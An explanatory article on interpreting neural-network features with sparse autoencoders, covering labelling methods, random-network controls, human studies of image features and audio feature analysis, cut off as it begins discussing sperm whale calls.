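# Checking what a model's internal feature encodes when people cannot perceive it

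## What a feature is and how people normally decide what it means

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, so nobody knows at first what the intermediate results represent. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of its recent work concerns features, which are patterns in the intermediate results that researchers treat as single units of what the network represents. For example, a feature might represent "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge".

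People usually learn what a feature encodes by looking at the inputs that activate it and seeing what they share. This works reasonably well for photographs and English sentences, but much less well for amino acid sequences or vibration sensor traces. It may fail altogether when the feature encodes something that no person has a word for.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. Researchers call these intermediate results activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 entries. A neuron is, loosely speaking, one entry in such a list.

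Studying neurons one at a time mostly fails because single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such attempts and this problem with them. Neuroscientists have also reported polysemantic neurons in animal brains.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, splits this explanation into two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network has more of these directions than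 neurons. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. These directions interfere only slightly as long as few are in use at once. If this picture is right, a polysemantic neuron is one that takes part in many directions, and the direction is the better unit to study.

### Sparse autoencoders

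Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to propose some. Take an activation list $x$ with $n$ entries. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each of $m$ features is present, where $m$ is usually many times larger than $n$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

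$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of feature activity. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each token over thousands of features, and no single feature would need to mean anything.

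A toy example shows the trade-off between reconstruction loss and the penalty. Suppose the activation list has two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, each of length one. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, all offsets are zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$. For the input $x = (-1.12, 1.66)$, the encoder's products are −1.12, 2.00 and −0.656, and ReLU leaves $f = (0, 2, 0)$. The decoder returns twice $d_2$, or (−1.2, 1.6), which misses by (0.08, 0.06). The reconstruction loss is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2, for a total of 0.21. Using 0.125 of feature 1 and 2.075 of feature 2 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.22, so the total would be higher. The example also shows a problem with reading neurons one at a time. Features 2 and 3 push the first entry by the same amount,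 so someone watching only that entry could not tell them apart.

Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

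Training an SAE again from different random starting values can produce a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing only those values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones). The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. An SAE feature is therefore best thought of as part of one possible way to divide up the activations.

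### How a feature gets its label

The directions an SAE finds don't come with names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) described the standard method for naming them in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and built an open version of the method.

1. **Collect.** They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model, recorded how strongly every feature fired, and pulled out passages on which a given feature was active.
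2. **Propose.** A reader looks at the passages and writes a label. For one feature the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".
3. **Predict.** A judge receives the label and a set of new passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which do not, and guesses which are which.
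4. **Score.** The researchers compare the guesses with the record.

The reader and judge used to be people, but they are now usually language models because an SAE can have millions of features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open version, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the labels were similar to those people write.

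The prediction step has several forms. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, particular tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature activates on those tokens. In simulation, which is the oldest form and takes the most compute, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values.

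*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a detection test on 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time for neurons in a network built so that few of them fire at once. For neurons in an ordinary network, it was right only 56.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, because those neurons are polysemantic.

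These scores depend a lot on how the test is set up. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the top-activating samples tend to be specific but miss much of what the feature does when it activates weakly, while labels written from the full range can become too broad to be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random test passages than on sets that include the most strongly activating ones, although SAE features still score higher than the alternatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label, and found that these choices dominate the variation in scores, so a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

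Two of the four steps, ranking inputs by activation strength and counting correct guesses, are mechanical and work the same way for sentences and seismograms. Whoever does the other two, whether a person or a language model, must be able to perceive the content. The reader has to notice what the samples have in common to propose a label, and the judge has to recognise that property in a new input to make a prediction.

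### Why a judge may be missing

The judge can be missing for different reasons, and the reason decides what could take the judge's place.

Sometimes people understand a concept but cannot easily recognise it in the data. A biologist knows what the active site of an enzyme is but cannot spot one by reading the letters of a protein sequence. The biologist can instead use a reference annotation, such as a database entry that records where the site lies. This works only where such annotations exist. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) had to leave unlabelled most of the features that best predicted a protein model's estimates of binding strength, because those features fire on small molecules for which few annotations exist.

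In other cases, the judge can see the content but lacks the expertise to interpret it. For example, a beginner can see where the pieces stand in twenty chess positions but may not find the similarity that a master would see at a glance. A more expert judge can solve this problem, if one is available and has the time.

The hardest case is a concept that no human has. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an AI system which outperforms every human-designed tool in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. No database lists such a concept and no expert can confirm it. It can also be hard to distinguish an unknown concept from a known one that appears where nobody expected it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). People would do this with simple carries, but the network used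 a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Mathematicians had known the Fourier transform for two centuries but had no reason to look for it there. Until someone did, the network's features would have seemed to encode something nobody could name.

A low label score is therefore hard to interpret, because the feature may be noise or may encode something definite that this particular judge cannot perceive.

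### Present, used, correctly named

Label scores measure how well a description fits a pattern of firing. Researchers have other tests, and these answer different questions.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain a piece of information, such as whether a product review is favourable. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, the activations carry that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. As Sharkey and colleagues put it, probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that in a large dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a given concept by chance.

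Ablation tests whether the model uses a feature. The researcher removes the feature from the activations and measures what changes in the rest of the computation. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with groups of features in GPT-2, comparing stable features, which reappear across SAE runs, with unstable ones, which rarely do. Unstable features also fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to keep the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still damaged the model's next-word predictions much more. The test doesn't require knowing what the features mean, which is a large part of its appeal when people can't read their content.

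Researchers can also interpret a feature by steering, which means turning it up or down and watching the output. This can reveal what a feature does even when the inputs that activate it are puzzling. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description and its detection score is only 0.6. They warn that a strong enough push can force any model into a fixed output, which then looks easy to interpret, so steering results are comparable only at equal strength.

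A control is the same test run on something that should fail it, such as a random direction, an untrained network or a label borrowed from another feature. It shows whether the test would have given the same result regardless.

Ablation and steering can show that a feature matters, but even a clear causal effect doesn't confirm the feature's label. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose such a model has a feature that fires on those fingers, and a researcher labels it "fish" after looking at its top-activating photographs. Ablating the feature makes the model worse at recognising fish, and strengthening it makes the model detect fish where there are none. Both results fit the label, even though the feature responds to fingers. They show that something along this direction contributes to the model's classification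 of fish, but "fish" and "fingers around a fish" predict the same change in that classification.

To choose between the two labels, someone has to test inputs on which they disagree, such as a fish in open water or a hand holding a trout-sized stick. This requires first thinking of the rival label, then finding or making the inputs. That takes a minute for a photograph, but it may be most of the work for a protein or a sensor trace.

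### High label scores from untrained networks

The labelling procedure itself needs a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran one on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and reported the awkward result in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the normal trained models and on three versions that should contain little or nothing learned: the models before training, the models with every weight replaced by random numbers of matching mean and spread, and the models randomized in the same way except for the learned embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers). As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same token produced a different input each time it appeared.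 They drew 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For the largest model, the curves of the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the noise control stays near 0.5. The paper also reports scores for individual features. In layers 0 to 16, ten features from the trained network score between 0.80 and 0.99, averaging 0.92. Ten from the network with random weights and learned embeddings score between 0.62 and 0.97, averaging 0.83. Ten from the noise control average 0.51. These samples are small, and the trained network does score higher on average. But the random network's scores are high enough that a researcher who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

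This is probably because each occurrence of a word enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random weights scramble that list without making different words look alike. An SAE can then find a direction for "papers" or "trainers", both of which appeared as features in untrained networks, and a judge can easily apply a label like that. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to more tokens, as expected if they become more abstract, while in randomised networks they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show anything extra that SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

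One of the printed features comes from layer 12 of a randomised network and fires on the word "hand". Its label begins "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", and it scores 0.917. Three of the five sample passages contain the phrase "on the other hand". A judge given this label looks for "hand" and answers correctly, so the false part of the label, about physical body parts and objects, barely lowers the score.

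Some interpretability researchers were unimpressed by the paper. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters blamed the scoring method rather than SAEs and noted that single-token features are the easiest to label. They also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features, along with others its researchers could not make sense of. Heap and colleagues' measurements of token spread support this reply, and I think it is mostly right about text. But it depends on people being able to read the features and see that the random ones are worse. Nobody can do that with proteins or sensor traces, so the score may be the only evidence available.

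Korznikov and colleagues extended the control by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the model. On Gemma 2 2B, their partly random SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72). The partly random SAEs also matched the trained ones on a causal editing test (0.73 against 0.72), in which a good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

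The closest matches come from a partly random version, whose directions start at random and may then move, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or above. A direction can stay within this limit and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, so the limit leaves more freedom than it seems to. When the researchers fixed the directions at random, probing scores held up, at 0.70 for both kinds of SAE in one comparison, but causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. When they instead fixed the encoder's weights, so that chance largely decided which inputs activated each feature, only about 30% of the features reached a label accuracy above 0.7.

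## How well people read image features they can see

Photographs are the easiest case for the standard labelling procedure, because almost anyone can see what the top-activating samples show. Researchers can therefore use them to measure how well people judge features when perception is not an obstacle. The results depend heavily on which test is used, and the best-known test has a flaw.

### The forced-choice test

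In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from people on 767 neurons in nine image models. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and they did no better on newer or larger models than on GoogLeNet, a network that was then almost a decade old.

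The two new images were the most and least activating ones in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew them from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, accuracy dropped sharply for both models they retested. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a neuron most and least, but not much about its ordinary behaviour. Text labels written from top-activating samples also reveal little about that behaviour.

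In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem, which is that a participant can pass the test by working out what the neuron does not respond to. If the least activating examples all show corn and one of the two new images does too, the participant can correctly choose the other without knowing what the neuron encodes.

To measure this effect, they reran the test on two of the nine models and replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the neuron. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (a convolutional network, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer, 1,840 trials).

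Baselines differ between models, which affects comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which makes ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

The reversal depends on correcting by subtraction, though. ResNet-50 could score at most 40 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 at most 46.4. As a share of that possible gain, the scores are 57.5% and 56.9%, which are almost equal. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point difference is no evidence of which model people understand better.

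### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to rule out. They tested six vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute activations for each patch. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, which learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. All six are similar in size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

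The researchers trained an SAE on each model's last layer. They chose 559 photographs, one for each of ImageNet's broader categories, and took the three features that contributed most to each one's classification. This gave 1,677 trials per model, spread over 545 to 1,305 different features. A typical feature therefore got only a few clicks, so the scores describe models better than they describe single features.

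In both tasks, participants first see a synthetic image and nine photographs that all strongly activate the feature, along with heatmaps of where the feature fires in each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

The first task measures localizability. The participant sees a new photograph and clicks where the feature should fire. Let $p$ be the share of pixels in that photograph's heatmap with a value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

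$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the pixels are at or below the average. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5. A click at the 85th percentile ranks halfway between the average and the maximum, so it scores 0.75, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. The adjustment is meant to give 0.5 the same meaning whether a feature fires on one small spot or across half the picture.

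The anchor differs slightly from the average score of random clicks, which is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$. This score is 0.40 in the example and equals 0.5 only when half the pixels lie below the average pixel value. Small, intense spots pull that value above most pixels, so random clicks score lower on focal features than on diffuse ones. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues wrote that random clicks average 0.5, but they dropped that sentence from the revision.

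A more serious concern is that most people who don't understand a feature would probably click on the main object rather than at random. Colin and colleagues report no control in which participants clicked after seeing uninformative examples, although that kind of control revealed the problem with the forced-choice test. We therefore don't know how much of a score could come from clicking on the main object, or whether that amount would be the same for every model.

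The second task measures semanticity. The participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions in two ways:

- **Plausibility** is how well the description matches small crops around the spot where the feature fires most strongly in each of the nine photographs. CLIP, which can compare text with images, computes the match. Scores run from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with crops from a different feature averages 0.19.
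- **Agreement** is how similar the descriptions are that different people give of the same feature, as measured by a language model that compares sentences.

Neither score measures how well a description matches the feature itself, so the mistaken label "fish" for a feature that responds to fishermen's fingers would do well on both. CLIP is also both the scoring model and one of the models compared, which could bias the results. However, six other scoring models, including SigLIP itself, also ranked ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the five models of equal size.

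### Scores by model

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives medians, except for confidence, which is an average. The second click column shows scores for the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| Model | Training | Clicks (%) | Clicks, HSIC (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
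| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People can read these features to a useful degree. Even for DINOv2, the median click landed where the heatmap value was well above average. ViT-B scores higher than all four foundation models of its size on clicks, plausibility and agreement.

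The May version claimed more broadly that every foundation model falls below both supervised models. The evidence for this is weaker, because ViT-S leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point on clicks and falls behind both with HSIC heatmaps. The revision mostly limits the claim to models of equal size, which leaves only one supervised model for comparison. That model also had an advantage, because it learned from categories that people had chosen, and the test used features that matter for sorting photographs into such categories.

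### Confident and wrong

Of the six models, DINOv2 drew the highest confidence from people, but it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small (3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale), and six models are too few to establish a general pattern. Still, people clearly read DINOv2 badly without being less confident. Other researchers have used DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features, perhaps because its features look convincing.

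In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 people named two image features and then predicted how strongly each would fire on different parts of new images. Most people correctly named "branches" and "water". Their predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while a language model given only written captions of the image parts reached 0.66 and 0.88. The study is very small, but it suggests that people find it easier to name a feature than to predict when it will fire.

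*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, a workshop paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), recommends that researchers measure whether independent evaluators understand a model, because experts may only confirm what they already expect. The DINOv2 result supports this, since a researcher who relied on how clear the features felt would have picked the wrong model.

### Are the hard features "superhuman"?

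Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models perform well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with the task but which people cannot easily understand. If so, some image features would already belong to the hardest case, where a feature encodes a concept that no human has.

Colin and colleagues' own results give little support to the idea that superhuman features drive performance. If they did, more capable models should be harder to interpret, but Colin and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict interpretability. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre list ImageNet accuracies for the same models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are almost equally accurate, at 84% and 83.9%, yet their click scores differ by almost nine points.

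However, data from six models cannot rule out a trade-off. The reported linear correlation between click score and accuracy is −0.48, which is not significant, but with so few models only a correlation beyond about ±0.81 would be. The result also depends on the method and on small changes in the scores. Ranking the models by their published scores gives a correlation of −0.75, but this becomes −0.55 if DINOv3 keeps its click score of 80 from the May version, because the 0.4-point difference changes its order relative to CLIP. "Capability does not predict interpretability" is therefore too strong a conclusion from these data.

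An experiment on a single model does show a trade-off between click score and accuracy. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a copy further trained on human judgements of which images look alike. The click score rose from 71.2 to 86.8, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. The copy's features covered smaller areas and looked less rich. The extra training may have removed useful features that people cannot understand. It may also have removed information about the surrounding scene, which people understand but cannot point to.

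DINOv2 has features of the second kind. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 32,000 features trained on DINOv2 and reports that classification relies on "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on the object. Other features track lighting or motion blur across the whole image. A feature that means roughly "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here" is easy to put into words, but someone who has just seen nine photographs of rabbits will probably click on the rabbit and score badly. The description "rabbit" would also score badly, because the crops would show grass.

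How widely a feature's activity spreads across an image might explain much of the gap between models. Across the six models, people do better when a model's features concentrate on smaller regions, with correlations of 0.91 for clicks and 0.99 for plausibility. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar link among individual neurons and found no reliable one, so this explanation is not settled either.

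A low score could also come from the SAE or the examples. Unstable SAE features are probably not the reason. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, 83.7% of DINOv2's features reappeared, the highest share of any model, and counting only the features that reappeared changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points. But a feature that reappears can still mix several concepts, and nine photographs may be too few to convey a complicated feature. The study therefore cannot tell whether a low score reflects a concept that people lack, a familiar concept spread across the image, a feature that mixes concepts, or a poor choice of examples.

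Edited images can settle some of these questions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. They first matched features to attributes using human annotations, then checked whether the matched features switched on or off when the attribute was edited. Of all the metrics they tried, only their matching score and this editing test reliably distinguished trained sparse autoencoders from untrained ones. But both work only for attributes that people have already annotated.

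## Features of speech, sound and animal calls in audio models

People in the image studies could see nine photographs at once and look back at any of them. Listeners have to hear audio clips one at a time and remember the first while listening to the last. Nine ten-second clips take a minute and a half, so listening to nine for each of the 6,144 features in a small audio SAE would take more than 150 hours.

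Choosing how much of a recording to play is also hard. The speech models below compute one list of activations for each 20-millisecond slice of sound, called a frame. A single frame sounds like a click, but the two seconds around it may contain twenty speech sounds, and the listener can't tell which of them activated the feature. Most recordings also contain several sounds at once, and a model may rely on a short gap or a band of frequencies that listeners don't notice.

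### Stability across training runs

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) tested what researchers can learn about audio features without relying on listeners alone. They trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sounds. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual speech. HuBERT was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts, by predicting hidden stretches of the audio.

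They first checked whether features reappear across training runs by comparing when the features fire. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-2 but compared the features' directions. Two features match if the frames on which both fire make up more than half of the frames on which either fires. For example, two features that each fire on 150 frames match if they share just over 100, so almost a third of each feature's frames can differ. The table gives the share of HuBERT's 6,144 features that had a match in a second run.

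| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

The paper's main claim, that over 50% of features are stable, is therefore true of speech in HuBERT's late layers but not of the model as a whole. For Whisper, the researchers compared two stages of the same training run, which is an easier test. The two models also share few features. Only 180 features in HuBERT's last layer, or 3%, had a match in Whisper's.

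A feature that reappears across SAE training runs is probably not an accident of one run's starting values, but its label can still be wrong. For example, if many training recordings contain a microphone hum, a feature for the hum may appear in every run, and researchers could still mislabel it as "breathing".

### Erasing a vowel

Aparin and colleagues also report that removing 19–27% of the features is enough to erase a concept, based on a test of a single vowel. They used recordings of five speakers reading out letters of the alphabet and ranked the features by how well each one picked out the letter "A". They then removed features in that order and trained a new classifier after each removal. Once 1,152 features (19%) were gone, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were gone.

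The result depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing only 160 to 400 features (3–6%) had the same effect. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure because a penalised classifier can miss information that remains. However, their unpenalised classifier was trained on more features than examples and was numerically unstable.

In the reverse test, one or two of the best features were enough to recognise a vowel. A feature can therefore be correctly labelled "A" even though hundreds of others carry the same information. If ablating that one feature changes nothing, that is not a good reason to reject its label.

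Another test checks labels more directly, using alignment software that records which speech sound occurs at each moment. Aparin and colleagues labeled a feature with a speech sound if that sound occurred in more than half of the frames where the feature fired. On test recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This scoring is generous, since about 50 features are active in an average frame and wrong labels are not penalized.

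### Steering and brain recordings

Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. To reduce these errors, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them from SAE features, took the 100 most predictive features and pushed each one in the direction that should prevent the error. False detections fell from 37% to 11% on average across three collections of noise and other sounds, while the share of words that Whisper got wrong in real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A push three times as strong almost eliminated false detections but raised the share of wrong words to 98.4%.

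Steering doesn't account for all of the 70%. On one of the three collections, false detections fell from 51% to 36% when the researchers passed the activations through the SAE without steering. They also counted a false detection whenever Whisper put the probability that a clip contained no speech below 50%, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how much text Whisper invents. A simpler method reduced false detections to about 22% without an SAE, by steering along the average difference in activations between clips that cause the error and clips that don't.

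The result is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that any label is correct, because the method did not require anyone to label the 100 features.

The last comparison used electrical recordings (EEG) from the scalps of 19 people listening to an audiobook. Aparin and colleagues tested 1,000 features from each model against the signal at one electrode. After correcting for the number of tests, they found significant correlations for about 15 of HuBERT's features and 10 of Whisper's. Many of these fire mostly on particular vowels. The correlations show that a few features follow something in speech that the brain also follows. That could be the vowel or the burst of loudness that comes with it, and the EEG signal alone can't separate the two.

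### Measuring sound instead of listening to it

Software can measure some properties of sound more precisely than any listener. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to interpret audio autoencoders, networks that compress sound into short lists of numbers and rebuild it. Music generators often work on these lists rather than on raw sound. The researchers trained SAEs on the lists from three kinds of autoencoder, measured pitch, loudness and timbre in 31 hours of music, and trained linear probes to predict each measurement from the SAE features.

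The probes chose among 66 bins for pitch and 20 each for loudness and timbre. They picked the correct pitch bin 75–87% of the time. Accuracy for loudness was 56–63% with one autoencoder, EnCodec, and 17–49% with the others. Timbre was hardest, at 17–46%. A probe's weights show how much each feature contributes to a given note, such as C5, and adding those weights to the features moves the sound towards that note. In a choral example, such edits left the other properties largely unchanged.

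This method can produce a wrong label because a probe can only detect what its designers chose to measure. Suppose a feature responds to soprano voices. Sopranos sing high notes, so the pitch probe may give the feature a large weight for those notes, and a researcher may label it "high pitch". A researcher who thought to test the feature on a flute playing the same notes would discover the mistake.

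The measurements can also be misleading. Paek and colleagues measure timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet, only by the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength. Two instruments can have the same centroid and still sound quite different. The pitch values are estimates from another neural network, and a quarter of the recordings are of drums, which often have no clear pitch.

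High probe accuracy is also weak evidence about what individual features encode, since the probe uses all of them together. Running Korznikov and colleagues' control, an SAE with fixed random directions, would show how much of the pitch result depends on what the audio SAEs learned.

### Captions written by other models

Language models can also label sound features if another model first describes the sound in text. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) built such a system for Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about recordings. For each feature, the system picks four clips, has a second audio model write a detailed caption for each, and prompts the language model Llama 3 to describe the sound concept the captions share.

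To choose the clips, the system multiplies a feature's average activation over a clip by the share of the clip's tokens on which it fires. If a feature fires at strength 10 on one token out of ten in clip A, and at strength 1 on all ten in clip B, both clips average 1, but clip A scores 0.1 and clip B scores 1. This method produced better labels than using the average alone, but it favours lasting sounds over brief ones, so it may mislabel features that respond to short events. For example, if a feature responds strongly to a knock on a door and weakly to rain, a long recording of rain may rank first.

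Faisal and colleagues compared the resulting labels with the names of sounds in a public collection. The labels scored 0.60 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed sounds. Control labels written from randomly chosen clips scored 0.15. The labels therefore depended on which clips were selected, and were not just plausible names generated by the captioning models. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 features rated the labels 4.29 out of 5 on average.

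These checks would still miss some important errors. The experts heard the same clips that had produced the labels, so they judged whether each label fits those clips, not whether it predicts when the feature fires on new ones. CLAP, a model that compares sounds with text, helped determine which features to label and also determined whether a label matched a reference name, so a sound that CLAP represents badly could be missed in both steps. The instruction to Llama 3 assumes that the captions have something in common, so the model may produce an answer even when they don't.

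Aparin and colleagues also tried captioning. Their captioning model labeled a feature that fires on the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The model had learned mostly from music and general sounds, so it had little ability to describe individual speech sounds. An expert who played the clips would hear a man speaking and probably approve the label, even though it misses the syllable.

When Faisal and colleagues steered Qwen2-Audio by setting emotion or gender features to new values, its answers shifted to the intended category in 47–75% of cases, compared with 4–13% when they steered single neurons. This gives some independent support to the labels for a few familiar categories, but it doesn't test the thousands of others.

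### Sperm whale calls

A patient listener can check a feature's label for speech or music, but nobody knows what to listen for in sperm whale calls. Sperm whales communicate in codas, series of clicks that last less than two seconds. Biologists sort codas by the number and timing of the clicks. Some types of coda identify a whale's clan, but what codas mean is otherwise unknown.

Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, used a neural network to look for properties that might matter. They trained three networks together on 2,209 real codas:

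- The generator turns 95 random numbers and a code of five bits into an artificial coda.
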